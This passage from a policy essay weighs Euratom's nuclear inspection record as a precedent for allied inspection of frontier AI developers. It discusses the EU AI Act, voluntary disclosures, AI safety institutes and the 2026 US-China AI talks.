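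Euratom is a weaker precedent for a bloc that contains the leading AI developers. The two strongest nuclear powers were outside Euratom, and its inspectors mainly watched a country that had no bomb. Allied inspectors would be well placed to guard against an accident or a reckless decision at one of the five to ten companies that Belfield has in mind. But if China fears that the bloc will gain a decisive advantage, even honest inspectors could not reassure it, because their own countries would share that advantage. The model therefore suits safety rules better than limits on power.

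### Present arrangements

The European Union's legal powers over AI come closest to Euratom's over nuclear material. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission, which also runs Euratom's inspections, to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. These powers cover American companies that offer their models in the EU. Krawec notes that developers can show compliance through voluntary measures in a code of practice. The Commission does not keep inspectors in data centres or maintain accounts of chips, and no outside body rechecks its conclusions.

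The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US President Donald Trump was hesitant to impose further safeguards on AI because he wants the United States to keep its lead. Developers already publish some information voluntarily. Krawec points to system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. She suggests adding incident reports, announcements of outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Voluntary reports are a start, but each company decides what goes into them.

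An international network of AI safety institutes has the right membership for an allied inspectorate. Belfield wrote in 2024 that it included Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU and several other governments, and that the British and American institutes had agreed to test at least one model jointly. The network's members share methods but have no treaty right to enter one another's data centres.

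Rival governments have also begun to discuss AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold a first meeting by November. According to The Straits Times, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

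None of these published terms would let one country inspect another, so neither could check whether the other was complying. Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Nineteen years without outside inspection

Euratom's early record weakens the argument that governments can manage the dangers of AI because they managed those of nuclear energy. Euratom began work in January 1958, and its 1973 agreement with the IAEA took effect in February 1977. Between those dates, Euratom's inspectors were the only international inspectors at most of the plants. During those nineteen years, France built its nuclear arsenal, and 200 tonnes of uranium disappeared without the public hearing of it.

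No catastrophe followed, but outside inspection cannot explain why in the years when it did not exist. Bomb material was slow and expensive to make, and West Germany had American protection and a great deal to lose. Luck may also have helped. If these factors limited the danger, the nuclear record is reassuring about AI only if something similar limits the danger from AI.

Baker's review of the record supports the same conclusion, finding no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. An earlier, weaker system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, though in each case somebody discovered the weapons programme, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. Governments thus had time to learn from their mistakes. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme in 1991, the IAEA's new powers took thirteen years to come into force in the Euratom countries.

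There may be much less time to set up inspections for AI. Belfield calculates that OpenAI's GPT-4, which appeared in 2023, took 10,000 times as much computing to train as its GPT-2 of 2019, and that another increase of that size is possible by 2030. Yet he expects the institutions he proposes to take "years or decades". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts that estimate with the pace of AI progress. Delay would also strengthen the side resisting inspection. Euratom's members gained better terms by withholding ratification, and a country that kept training models during the talks would gain better models as well as better terms.

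The long delay does support the modest hope that a partial system among allies can be worth having even if outsiders arrive late, provided the danger grows slowly. Baker and colleagues add that a severe shock can make rivals cooperate quickly, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The IAEA's agreement with Euratom took effect more than fourteen years after that crisis.
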